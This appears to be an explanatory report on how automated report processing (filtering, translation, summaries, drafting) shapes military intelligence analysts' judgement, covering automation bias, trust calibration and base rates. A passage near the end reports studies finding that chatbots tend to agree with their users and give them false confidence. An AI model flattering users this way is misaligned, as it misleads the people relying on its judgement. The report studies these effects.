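# Human-machine teaming in intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance: how automated report processing affects analyst judgement

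## What do surveillance analysts do, and which parts of the work are now automated?

Intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance (ISR) is the military name for collecting information about an adversary or an area and turning it into something commanders can use. The raw material runs from drone video, satellite photographs and intercepted phone calls to informants' accounts, news and social media. Analysts sort it, work out what it means and write a judgement for somebody who has to act. Martin, in *AI and expertise*, describes the arrangement as a delegation. A policymaker cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so she hands an intelligence service both the sensing and the making sense. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst; the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence published the article.)

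Analysts now delegate a growing share of report processing to software. Report processing covers everything done to incoming reports before anyone writes a judgement: sorting, translating, tagging, combining, summarising and drafting. A decision aid is a program that gives a person an alert, label, summary or recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. The person and the aid together make up a human-machine team, which should be judged by its joint result. That result includes at least speed and accuracy, which do not always improve together. A tool that halves an analyst's reading time may leave her conclusions no better, or make them worse.

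### One intercepted call, from antenna to judgement

The US Army divides the work into collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. For *Human Factors in Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance*, Bakdash, Pizzocaro and Preece (2014) interviewed fourteen American soldiers about how this works in practice, for between twenty minutes and two and a half hours each. All had worked with ISR on deployment, most of them as intelligence officers, collection managers or analysts. The sample is small, the interviews are more than a decade old, and they concern units in the field more than national agencies. Still, the soldiers' complaints show where in the process decisions are made.

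Suppose a brigade wants to know whether an armed group is moving rockets through a valley.

The first step is collection, which means deciding which sensor to send, where, and for how long. The soldiers said that it was extremely rare to find anything useful without some prior idea of what to look for. The choice of sensor can also change what is being observed. Some drones are so loud that soldiers nicknamed them "flying lawnmowers", and people on the ground who hear one know that somebody is watching. In this case the collection manager sends an aircraft that can pick up mobile phones, and it records a forty-second call.

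Processing turns the recording into something a person can work with. A person or a program cleans up the sound, transcribes it, translates it and attaches a time and a place. For a drone clip, the equivalent steps are decoding the video, aligning it with a map and cutting the hours in which nothing moves. A linguist doing this by hand decides whether the call is worth transcribing when hundreds of others are waiting, and then what the speaker said. If he said that "the melons" leave on Tuesday, the linguist has to decide whether to translate the phrase literally or note that "melons" may be code for something else.

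In exploitation, an analyst tries to determine what the item shows, such as whether the voice is the same as last week's, or whether the long shape under the tarpaulin in the drone clip is a rocket launcher or a load of pipes. Picture quality limits what she can identify, and the military grades imaging sensors on a standard scale by how accurately human analysts can detect and identify targets with them. The analyst then writes a short report on this one source, stating what it contains and how sure she is.

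Dissemination means deciding who gets that report. Bakdash and colleagues heard that units could not easily pass highly classified material to coalition partners or lower echelons. Lowering the classification might take weeks or months, and the soldiers had no automated or semi-automated system for doing it. The company patrolling the valley may therefore never receive the report about the call most relevant to it.

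The report finally reaches an all-source analyst, who compares its findings with information from other sources. The US National Academies' *A Decadal Survey of the Social and Behavioral Sciences* (2019) describes the work. The analyst keeps a list of important questions and sets up searches to stay current. She weighs the importance and accuracy of what she finds, looks for links to what she already knows, and writes. Then she cites her sources, coordinates with colleagues and defends the text against edits. The committee adds that an analyst could ask many questions of any body of material but, working alone, may get to only a few.

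For the valley, she has the call, the drone clip and an informant who mentioned a truck. She must decide whether all three concern the same truck, and whether the informant saw it himself or heard about it from the man on the phone, in which case she has two sources, not three. She must also decide how certain to sound, and she writes that the group "probably" moved rockets on Tuesday night. She may not have heard the call or watched the clip herself, and every earlier choice, by a person or a machine, has shaped the material she works from.

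### Four stages, six jobs

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) is usually used to describe which parts of such work a machine does. It splits any task into acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. A modern car can automate all four during parking. The rear camera acquires information, software analyses an echo to calculate a distance, a "brake now" warning gives the chosen action, and the automatic brake carries it out.

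A designer can automate each stage to any degree, from not at all to fully, without changing the others. At the first stage, a program may highlight some incoming items and leave the rest on the screen, or it may remove the rest. Parasuraman and his co-authors treated removal as the higher level of automation because the person can no longer see the raw material.

The six jobs that software does with reports fit the model as follows.

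| Job | What it does in the valley case | Stage | What the analyst still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Puts this call among the fifty worth hearing | Acquiring | What to search for, and whether to sample the discarded calls |
| Translating | Turns the speech into English text | Analysing | Whether to go back to the recording |
| Tagging people and places | Attaches a name to the voice, or "truck" to a shape | Analysing | Whether the tag is right |
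| Combining sources | Links the call, the clip and the informant | Analysing | Whether all three concern one truck |
| Summarising | Reduces forty reports to a paragraph | Analysing | Which originals to open |
| Drafting | Proposes "the group probably moved rockets on Tuesday" | Choosing | Whether to accept, change or discard the sentence |

Some of these placements are arguable. Plain transcription is close to acquiring, but translation is analysis, because the program settles on one meaning where the original may allow several. A summary adds a second round of filtering, since the reader does not see what the program leaves out. Drafting belongs to the third stage only when the program supplies the conclusion, because putting an analyst's own conclusion into the house format involves very little choice. None of the six jobs reaches the fourth stage, which begins when software sends the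 finished report to its readers without a person releasing it.

### Words for errors, and for trust

A smoke alarm can illustrate most of the terms used to describe errors. It is a hit if the alarm sounds when the kitchen is on fire, a miss if it stays silent while a sofa smoulders, and a false alarm if it sounds because of burnt toast.

The base rate is how common the thing sought is among all the items examined. Kitchen fires are much rarer than burnt toast, so even a good smoke alarm goes off mostly because of toast. The effect is far stronger in surveillance. Suppose, for illustration, that ten of 10,000 video clips show a launcher, and a program catches nine of the ten but wrongly flags one per cent of the rest. It produces nine hits and about a hundred false alarms. Its reliability, the share of all clips, flagged or not, that it classifies correctly, is 99 per cent, but about eleven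 out of twelve flags are false. An analyst who learns to dismiss the flags will be right most of the time but will sooner or later dismiss a real launcher.

A car's satellite navigation illustrates the difference between trust and reliance. Trust is an attitude, the driver's belief that the device will help her in a place she does not know, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Reliance is what she does, such as taking the turning, checking a map first or ignoring the instruction. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a driver who is late and has no map may follow a device that she thinks is poor.

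Automation bias is relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies, as when a driver follows a satnav past a "road closed" sign. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of relying on it too little, as when the driver stops using the satnav after one bad detour, even though it is still more accurate than her own guesses. Fluent text may be a new cause of automation bias. According to *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, machine-generated assessments sound authoritative and analysts may give them too much weight. Experiments are needed to establish how often this happens.

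### In use in 2026

Computer vision, software that finds objects in pictures, came into American military intelligence chiefly through Project Maven. The Pentagon started the project in 2017 because it had more drone video than its staff could watch. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief in June 2026 describes full-motion video analysis, which once needed extensive manual work, as increasingly automated and continuous. It cites a former director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency on the wider change. In the model's terms, this is tagging with some filtering.

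The same article describes a Human Language Technology programme at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. The programme identifies speakers and translates more than ninety languages, and analysts use it to triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant fraction. In the valley case, a program might well select the call, identify the speaker and translate the conversation into English before any linguist listened. The accounts of both Maven and the NSA programme come from a commentator rather than the agencies, and include no error rates.

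The testimony about the CIA's use of AI is better, because Ewbank (2024) ran the agency's digital directorate until early that year. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the U.S. Intelligence Community* lists triage, translation and transcription as jobs that AI already did there. Ewbank also describes OSIRIS, a platform that the agency's Open Source Enterprise built for public material. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, summarises that material, and a chatbot answers follow-up questions. She stresses that OSIRIS "does not produce analytic products". It helps specialists make sense of large volumes of text before they write the products themselves.

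Thousands of analysts across the eighteen US intelligence agencies were using OSIRIS by the spring of 2024, according to Fortune (2024). In an interview with Fortune (2024) that spring, the CIA's technology chief called it the only large language model in wide use that the agency had disclosed, and added that other algorithms processed foreign-language material, including video. Any public list of such systems includes only those that agencies have chosen to disclose.

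The military also has general-purpose chatbots. In December 2025, the Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, an assistant for its entire workforce, with Google's Gemini as the first model. It can summarise and draft text for intelligence staff, but the department did not build it for intelligence analysis, and its existence is little evidence of how analysts reach judgements. ChatDIA, from the Defense Intelligence Agency, is closer to analysts' work. *AI+Intelligence Summit*, the Special Competitive Studies Project's account of a conference it hosted in April 2026, lists ChatDIA among the tools that specialists can deploy to operational commands in as little as three months.

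### The CIA's machine-written report

Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said at that conference on 9 April that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

Accounts differ on how much of the CIA report AI produced alone. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) says only that the agency used AI to generate a report. SCSP, which hosted the speech where the report was disclosed, calls it "AI-assisted". Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) has the strongest wording. It states that no human was involved, then says two paragraphs later that this "may be" the first such report. The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, calls it "fully autonomous". These accounts all rely on the same speech, so they are not independent evidence. None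 gives the report's subject or sources, or says whether an officer read it before it went out. In June, CIA director John Ratcliffe spoke about the agency's adoption of AI but did not mention the report, according to the text on the CIA's website, *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (Ratcliffe, 2026).

The kind of report matters as much as the degree of autonomy. Legal Tech Monitor's *The Silent Revolution* (2026), an attendee's account, links the report to the Directorate of Operations, which runs informants and circulates what they say. The Directorate of Analysis assesses what that information means. If this uncorroborated detail is right, a program wrote up what a source had reported, which is a different task from judging whether the rockets moved. Until the agency says more, the safe reading is that a model produced the text of one report and that "without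 human involvement" is a journalist's phrase.

It may not be the first American intelligence product of its kind. In a discussion of imagery, The Cipher Brief states that some AI-generated products already go to senior policymakers with minimal human involvement. If that is true, software used in imagery work has come close to the fourth stage, carrying out the action.

### Planned

Ellis's speech was mostly about the future. The CIA intends to build AI "coworkers" into all its analytic platforms, within two years according to Semafor. Defense One quotes him as saying that they will "help draft key judgments", edit for clarity and compare drafts against the agency's standards for analytic writing, but will not do analysts' thinking for them. They would also triage material and flag trends. Defense One describes the triage agents as a plan, while Legal Tech Monitor reports that they are already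 in use. Within ten years officers would manage teams of AI agents. In the National Academies' terms, that is a step from automation, where a machine performs a set task in a predictable way, to autonomy, where it chooses a course of action to suit the circumstances.

Agencies are starting to introduce some of this. Ellis said on 8 September 2026 that the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*, which does not specify the tasks. Ratcliffe described an effort to standardise the agency's data and train officers in the new tools, and insisted that only people can decide which path to follow. A new AI centre at the NSA is due to start taking shape in October and reach full capacity in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026), a trade-press article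 citing an unnamed source. *Spycraft and Intelligence in the AI Era* (2025), also in *Studies in Intelligence*, proposes a more radical scheme, not in use at any agency, in which collection, analysis and dissemination would run at the same time and adjust to one another.

Of the plans for automation, drafting key judgements bears most on analysts' own thinking. In the National Academies' 2019 sketch, the analyst selects a working hypothesis before the machine prepares a draft for her review. Ellis's remarks do not specify the order. An analyst might reach a conclusion and ask for help phrasing it, or she might open a document that already contains one. In the second case, the program is choosing among answers as well as analysing information, and the analyst is checking a judgement instead of forming one. According to The Cipher Brief, Ellis said analysts are already experimenting with how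 to evaluate, validate and cite AI-enabled insights. The publication lists how to tell machine synthesis from human judgement in a finished report as an open question.

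## How does automated processing change what an analyst sees and concludes?

Software can mislead an analyst even when everything it writes is true. A filter may drop the one report that would have changed her mind, and an accurate summary may omit that the source has lied before. The type of error, and whether she could notice it, depend on the task the program is doing.

### What a filter drops

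American embassies and the State Department exchange about 3,000 cables a day, according to Barnett Koven of the contractor Accenture Federal Services. He gave the figure in ChinaTalk's *The Manhattan Project, Take Two*, an interview sponsored by his employer. Most of any collection that large will go unread with or without a filter, but a filter makes the choice of what to read less random.

Suppose 10,000 reports arrive overnight and 50 of them are relevant to the analyst's question. Her filter passes 92 per cent of the relevant reports and 4 per cent of the rest.

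| | Matter | Do not matter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed to the analyst | 46 | 398 | 444 |
| Dropped | 4 | 9,552 | 9,556 |
| All reports | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

In an eight-hour shift, the analyst has about 65 seconds for each of the 444 reports. If she had picked 444 reports at random, she would have found about two of the 50. The filter therefore helps her greatly, and it is hard to argue from these numbers that she should work without one.

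Still, nine out of ten reports on her screen are irrelevant, and 65 seconds per report is enough time to skim a page but not to find and listen to the original recording. She also never sees four discarded reports that matter. She could sample the discarded pile, but reading 100 of those reports would take nearly two hours and give her roughly a 4 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four. For a 50 per cent chance, she would have to read about 1,500, which would take more than three full shifts.

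The analyst therefore sees 398 false alarms a day but almost none of the important reports that the filter wrongly drops. If she complains, it will be about the false alarms. Making the filter stricter, the obvious response, would probably cause it to drop more important reports.

A program that learned from last year's reports is most likely to drop the ones that don't resemble them, such as calls in an unfamiliar dialect or calls that use a new code word. Losing four reports out of 50 is therefore more serious than it would be if the reports were interchangeable. If all four concern "the melons" under a new name, the analyst loses the whole subject. The soldiers whom Bakdash and colleagues interviewed blamed the scarcity of useful finds partly on too much material from too many separate sources. A filter relieves that overload by fixing in advance what counts as relevant.

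### Highlighting

The program could instead leave all 10,000 reports on the screen and highlight the 444. The analyst could then still read any report, but if she spent half her shift on the highlighted ones, she would have only a second and a half for each of the others.

The analyst has good reason to start with the highlighted reports. Overall, one report in 200 matters, but among those without a highlight, only about one in 2,400 does. She can still go wrong by reading too much into a missing highlight. If a launcher detector leaves a frame of drone video unmarked, the frame probably contains no launcher of a type the program can recognise, but it may well show a school letting out beside the road. A box around one vehicle also draws her eye to that vehicle, leaving her less attention for the rest of the picture.

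### One source, counted twice

Software should help analysts a great deal in linking reports. An analyst working alone may never discover that a truck in a drone video and a truck described by an informant passed the same checkpoint. However, linked reports appear to corroborate each other, and whether they do depends on where each report came from.

Suppose the analyst initially thinks there is a 10 per cent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that the group moved rockets. Two reports then arrive. Each is four times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false, so each favours the claim 4 to 1. Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating a probability on new evidence. Its simplest form multiplies the starting odds by the strength of each independent piece of evidence.

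- If the two reports are independent, the odds become 1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9, a probability of 64 per cent.
- If both repeat one source, the second adds nothing. The odds become 1/9 × 4 = 4/9, a probability of 31 per cent.

The same two documents could justify her writing "probably" in one case and "probably not" in the other. The error grows quickly with the number of copies. Five copies of one report, counted as five sources, would raise the claim's probability to 99 per cent.

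Real cases often fall between independent reports and pure repeats. Two informants from one village may each have seen something and then talked it over. If the second report is therefore worth only 2 to 1, the resulting probability is 47 per cent. Even a pure repeat can add evidence if the doubt is about transmission, such as whether the first translator heard the word correctly.

Software easily makes one source look like several. Suppose an informant tells his story to a police contact and an embassy officer, who each write it up in different words, and a local news site picks up the police version. A program that removes duplicates by comparing text finds no match. A tagging program then attaches the same names and place to all three documents, and another program combines them and presents them as three reports that agree. Intelligence officers call this circular reporting. It predates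 computers, but software speeds it up and may remove the person who would have remembered reading the same odd detail earlier.

Merging reports too aggressively causes the opposite error. If two independent sources describe a truck in similar words and the program treats them as one, the analyst's estimate stays at 31 per cent when it should rise to 64.

### Summaries and missing doubts

US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the rest of the American military, built several summarising tools during the 2026 war with Iran. Vincent (2026) interviewed the command's chief data and AI officer in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, and The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* sets out the officer's claims. One tool picked out State Department cables likely to affect the command's access to bases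 and airspace, and summarised them. Another summarised the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, a task that had taken staff four to five working hours.

That is roughly a thousandfold gain in speed if the official is right, but there was no independent check of the time savings. The official also gave no figure for how much the 15-second version left out or got wrong.

A summary saves time by omission, and doubts are easy to omit. Take an informant's report which reads: "A cousin of the driver, whom we have not met, heard that the load might be rockets." A one-line summary could be: "Source reports truck carried rockets." The cousin has gone, along with the hearsay and the "might". A reader of the short version has no reason to suspect that the long one was so feeble. (How often language models make this kind of cut, and whether they stick to a sound answer under pressure,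 are questions for experiments.)

Losing hedges matters more when one judgement rests on another, because the uncertainty compounds. Suppose the analyst is 80 per cent sure that the truck belongs to the group, 80 per cent sure that it carried rockets if it does, and 80 per cent sure that it was heading for the valley if it carried them. The chance that all three are true is then 51 per cent. If a summary drops the hedge at each step, the next reader takes all three judgements as facts and bases further conclusions on them.

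The Cipher Brief's *What AI Can and Can't Do for US Intelligence* calls the stacking of judgements without proper caveats "layering", and counts it among the failings of the analysis of weapons of mass destruction before the Iraq war. Analysts made that mistake without language models. Software can preserve caveats as easily as it can lose them, if it is designed to. The article argues for using software because a tool could show how much weight each part of an argument carries and how the analysts' thinking has changed over time.

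Copying and pasting a report into an AI tool can lose its context. Daniel Suitor, a former government targeting analyst who now works for the AI vendor Legion Intelligence, describes this problem in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle*. If an analyst pastes only the body of a report, the tool may not receive the report's origin, its handling restrictions or the known limits of its source. A colleague who reviews the result won't know what the analyst left out. Suitor wants every handoff to include that context, the original question, the evidence on both sides and a record of which AI suggestions the analyst accepted or rejected. His company sells systems to this market, so he has an interest in the diagnosis, but it is plausible because pasting plain text doesn't preserve provenance, the record of where a statement came from and how it was handled along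 the way.

### A draft that looks finished

Drafting software can put any judgement, sound or weak, into house style in seconds. In intelligence writing, source references, standard confidence phrases and a measured tone suggest to the reader that one person has weighed the sources and another has reviewed the text. A language model can reproduce these features even when nobody has weighed the sources or reviewed the text.

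*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) reviews research on why people rely too heavily on language models. It argues that users confuse polish with reliability, an effect it calls expert mimicry. According to the review, current models also cannot reliably express their uncertainty, so a reader learns little from a confident tone. In 2026, a chatbot-assisted report nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which relays CNN's reporting.

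Mistakes may also do more harm when a program proposes conclusions than when it sorts incoming reports, because proposing conclusions is a higher level of automation. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), a study of electricity-grid control, cites earlier work by Onnasch and colleagues for the point that automation errors do the most damage at the highest levels of automation.

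ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* describes an Arizona court commissioner who had to assess police reports written with AI. One officer disclosed that he had used Draft One, a program that turns body-camera audio into a draft police report. The commissioner gave the narrative limited weight because he had little information about how much the AI had contributed. In a drink-driving case, he found no probable cause and released the suspect. The trooper's AI-assisted report included an assurance that every fact was based on the trooper's own account, but that account was not in the file, so the commissioner had nothing to compare the report with. An intelligence consumer may be worse off than the commissioner if nobody discloses that a program wrote the draft.

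Shared drafting tools could also bring back the double-counting problem. Ibrahim and colleagues cite randomised experiments in which writers using a language model produced less varied ideas and converged on similar phrases, even after they stopped using it. Those writers were not intelligence analysts. But if three analysts start from the same model's draft and reach the same conclusion, their agreement should count for less than three independent opinions, as with the informant's three write-ups.

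### Asking a leading question

An analyst can also get a misleading answer from a program that does exactly what she asks. Andrew Moore, a computer scientist, gave an example in an interview in November 2026. He had been director of Google Cloud AI before US Central Command hired him as its first adviser on AI, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023). He also founded a startup, Lovelace AI, and had testified to Congress that the Pentagon lacked urgency in adopting AI, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor*.

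Moore's example comes from a second-hand report in Persian by the Iranian outlet Young Journalists Club, so the exact words are uncertain. The outlet introduces it with a remark about deliberate crimes by the American military. In its version, a member of the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be linked to military activity. He asks an AI system for evidence that proves the idea instead of testing it. Within seconds he has 15,000 items that appear to support him, but the house may still be the wrong target.

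A search can mislead an analyst even when every item it returns is true. The program ranks material by how closely it fits the request, so a request that assumes a conclusion favours material that supports it. If an analyst asks for reports linking a black pickup to armed men, sightings of black pickups near armed men rank high. A record showing that the pickup belongs to a baker, who has parked it in the same place every night for six years, appears far down the list or not at all. If a language model then summarises the top results, the summary omits the baker's record.

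Fifteen thousand items are better compared with what the same request would return about an innocent pickup than with none. In a closely watched city full of black pickups, that might also be thousands. If the list would be about equally long either way, it supports the suspicion and the innocent explanation equally, at 1 to 1. In the terms of the rocket example, a 10 per cent suspicion stays at 10 per cent. The article adds, apparently as its own point and not Moore's, that many of the items could come from a single original source.

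In a conversation, a chatbot can mislead users even when they phrase their questions well. Defense One reported in March 2026 on a Princeton paper about chatbots' tendency to agree with their users. The paper found that a popular chatbot's default replies affected people much as confirming evidence would, and gave them false confidence. *The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (2026), an opinion piece in Small Wars Journal, warns of human-AI echo chambers in national security, where the person's biases and the machine's reinforce each other. That is a reasonable extrapolation from findings like Princeton's, but showing that it happens in national security would require evidence from analysts at work.

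### Why people miss the machine's errors

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, the psychologists who introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s, distinguished errors of omission from errors of commission. A person makes an error of omission when she fails to notice or act on something because the aid gave no alert. For example, an analyst might never open a report about rockets because the software didn't highlight it. An error of commission is following the aid despite contradictory information in front of her, such as accepting the label "launcher" when the wider frame shows men unloading drainpipes.

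Both definitions assume that the analyst could have known better. When a filter deletes a report outright, she could not have caught the omission by being more vigilant, and the fault lies with the filter and whoever set it up. The studies of overreliance on language models that Ibrahim and colleagues describe mostly concern errors of commission, where the researcher can see the bad output that the user accepted. Omissions are harder to study because, outside an experiment, nobody has a list of what the user should have seen.

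The usual explanation is complacency, which Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 research review described as poor monitoring of an automated system, mainly when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. They found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not eliminate it. They attributed both complacency and automation bias to lapses in attention, in which the operator looks at the raw data less often or looks without taking it in.

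If checking a report against its original takes five minutes, the analyst with 444 reports would spend three hours and forty minutes checking one in ten, which would cut her reading time to about 35 seconds per report. Young Journalists Club quotes a researcher who raised a similar worry at a congressional human rights hearing in September 2026. The researcher warned that human approval may become a formality when systems produce output faster than an operator can assess it.

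Much of the older research used cockpit and control-room tasks, in which people did several things at once. In a 2017 review aimed at medicine, Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people who had only one task, and suggested that the difficulty of checking might explain it. This matters for intelligence work because an analyst who doubts a translation has to find the recording and somebody who speaks the dialect, whereas a pilot can verify many alarms by glancing at another dial.

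*From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College publication, cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people watch a failure-prone system more closely. A hypothetical example shows how reduced checking can offset part of the benefit of a more reliable aid. Suppose a poor aid makes ten errors in 100 outputs, and its user checks 80 per cent of the outputs and catches every error in those she checks. On average, two errors get through. If a better aid makes one error in 100 outputs and its user checks only 10 per cent of them, an average of 0.9 errors get through.

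An error by the better aid has a 90 per cent chance of surviving, against 20 per cent for the poor aid, but the better aid still leaves fewer errors in the finished work. The poor aid would leave fewer only if its user caught more than nine errors in ten. Zerilli's point therefore holds for each rare error, but it holds for the total damage only if people watch the poor system very closely or the good system's rare errors are unusually harmful. They might be, if the good system fails mainly in situations that nobody has met before.

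### Or is it sensible to check less?

An analyst who seldom checks a reliable system may not be complacent. Moray and Inagaki argued in 2000 that infrequent checking does not prove complacency by itself, since a perfectly rational monitor would also check seldom and miss some faults. Ibrahim and colleagues describe related research that treats skipped checks as a consequence of limited time and mental capacity.

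If an automated aid is wrong once in 100 outputs and each output takes five minutes to check, an analyst spends 500 minutes on average, more than a full shift, to find one error. That time is not justified if the typical error is a misspelt place name, but it is if an error could put the wrong house on a target list. With an aid that is wrong once in ten outputs, finding an error takes 50 minutes on average. The analyst should therefore check the more reliable aid less often, and she is complacent only if she checks it less than the likelihood and consequences of an error warrant.

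An experiment could test whether people skip checks out of complacency or to save time by fixing the aid's error rate, the harm a mistake does and the time a check takes, and then calculating how often a sensible person would check. It could then vary those quantities. Someone who is rationing her time should check more as soon as mistakes become more harmful, checks become quicker or she learns that the aid has become less accurate, whereas a complacent person would change her habits slowly or not at all. Eye-tracking offers another test. If someone looks at the contradicting evidence for long enough to read it and still agrees with the aid, saving time is a poor explanation for her agreement.

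Defense One also reports a recent finding by Wharton researchers that people followed a language model's judgement even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers named "cognitive surrender". This is hard to explain as sensible rationing of checks, because these people already knew the answer was wrong. But they were users of language models in general, and an analyst who signs her work and answers for it may behave differently.

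Even a sensible analyst needs to know how often the aid fails before she can decide how much to check its work, and she may not learn this from her own experience. After a week with the filter, she has seen about 2,000 false alarms but probably none of the 20 reports it should have passed but didn't.

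## What is the right amount of trust in a machine, and do military users give it?

An analyst who cannot read 10,000 reports has to trust her filter to some degree. In principle, she should trust it as much as its performance on the task warrants. The right level is harder to determine in practice, and there is little evidence on whether military users get it right. The two most direct studies tested 236 cadets and 17 pilots, none of whom were working as intelligence analysts.

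### Matching trust to the machine

Much of the later research builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that treats trust as an attitude that matters only when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Trust would not matter if the analyst had nothing to lose when the filter failed.

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. People who trust a machine too much rely on it when they should not. For example, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. People who trust a machine too little reject useful automation, as some paper-mill operators did with automated controllers.

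An analyst's trust in machines can be right on average but wrong for individual programs. Suppose she uses three translation programs that are right 60, 80 and 95 per cent of the time, and treats each as if it were right about 80 per cent of the time. She believes too much of the worst one's output and wastes time checking the best one's. Lee and See call this poor resolution, meaning that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust.

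They use "specificity" to mean whether a person trusts the right part of a system at the right moment. A program may transcribe clear speech well but identify speakers badly, so an analyst who trusts it as a whole will misjudge at least one of its functions. The program may also do worse this week than last because the phone line is noisy or the group has changed its code words.

People can base their trust in a machine on its past performance, on how it works, or on what its designers built it for. An analyst cannot easily judge a report filter by its past performance, because she never sees the relevant reports it leaves out. Knowing how it works can partly make up for that. If she knows the filter was trained on last year's reports, she can distrust it on reports that use a new code word before it has missed any.

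### When "90 per cent accurate" means 16 per cent right

Even a complete and accurate record of a program's performance does not give the analyst a single figure for how far to trust it. Suppose a program searches drone clips for rocket launchers. It flags 90 per cent of the clips that show one and 10 per cent of the clips that don't. The analyst uses it first on 1,000 clips of a known launch site, where half show a launcher, and then on 1,000 clips from a general search, where 2 per cent do.

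| | Launch site | General search |
|---|---|---|
| Clips with a launcher | 500 | 20 |
| Hits | 450 | 18 |
| Misses | 50 | 2 |
| False alarms | 50 | 98 |
| Share of all clips classified correctly | 90% | 90% |
| Share of flags that are right | 90% | 16% |
| Share of unflagged clips with no launcher | 90% | 99.8% |

The program is equally accurate in both places, but nine in ten of its flags are right at the launch site and fewer than one in six are right in the general search. A missing flag, however, is more reliable in the general search. An analyst who moves there from the launch site should trust a flag much less and a missing flag slightly more, so no single level of trust in the program is correct for both jobs.

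A flag that is right 16 per cent of the time is still useful, because a flagged clip in the general search is nearly eight times as likely to show a launcher as a clip picked at random. The clip is worth looking at, but a report of a launcher based on the flag alone would usually be wrong. For 90 per cent of flags in the general search to be right at the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

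If a second program with the same error rates also flagged the clip, and the two programs' errors were independent, the chance that the clip showed a launcher would rise to 62 per cent. But two programs trained on similar pictures will probably mistake the same drainpipes for rockets, in which case the second flag adds little.

A useless program can even score higher on overall accuracy than a useful one. A program that never flagged anything would classify 98 per cent of the clips in the general search correctly, more than the 90 per cent program, but would never find a launcher. To set her trust correctly, an analyst needs the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and some idea of how common launchers are where she is looking, which is often what she is trying to find out.

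### What a visible mistake does to trust

Few people do this arithmetic. They start with an impression, and change it when they see the machine succeed or fail.

Some of that impression forms before a person uses the system. *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) describes a model by Hoff and Bashir in which initial trust depends on the person's culture, age and personality, the situation, and their existing knowledge of the system. Lee and See add reputation and gossip to these factors. An analyst may therefore have a firm opinion of a new tool because a colleague hated it.

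*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University in Oklahoma did a detection task with help from an automated aid. Students with no experience of the aid tended to assume it was trustworthy, and some relied on it even when their own judgement was better. After seeing it make mistakes, students tended to distrust it too much. According to the summary by Abbass and colleagues, they trusted the aid less even when it was outperforming them.

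Experience can lead people to underrate an aid that performs better than they do, and an invented example shows one way this can happen. A student judges 200 pictures and is right about 160 of them, while the aid is right about 180, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 52 pictures. The aid is right in 36 of those disagreements, but if the student trusts her own judgement every time, she will think the aid made 52 mistakes. It actually made 20, and she noticed only 16 of them because she made the same mistake on the other four.

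In Dzindolet's experiments, a running score corrected this impression. Students who got continuous feedback comparing the aid's performance with their own stopped underusing it, even if they did not see its individual decisions. Explaining why the aid might err also restored trust. However, students given the explanation relied on the aid more even when this was not warranted, so restored trust can be as badly calibrated as the trust it replaces.

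The participants were students doing short tasks with known answers. An analyst rarely gets a running score, because she may not learn for months, or ever, whether the rockets moved. She is therefore more likely to keep a first impression like the student's 52 mistakes, at least for the outputs she can see and disagree with.

### What people say and what they do

Lee and See explain why people's answers to a trust questionnaire may not predict what they do. Beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the machine, and the intention leads to use only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an aid but have no time to switch it on, find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves, or trust herself more.

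A questionnaire's scores can even predict the opposite of what they are meant to. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who used a scale designed to identify people likely to be complacent about automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those with low scores detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

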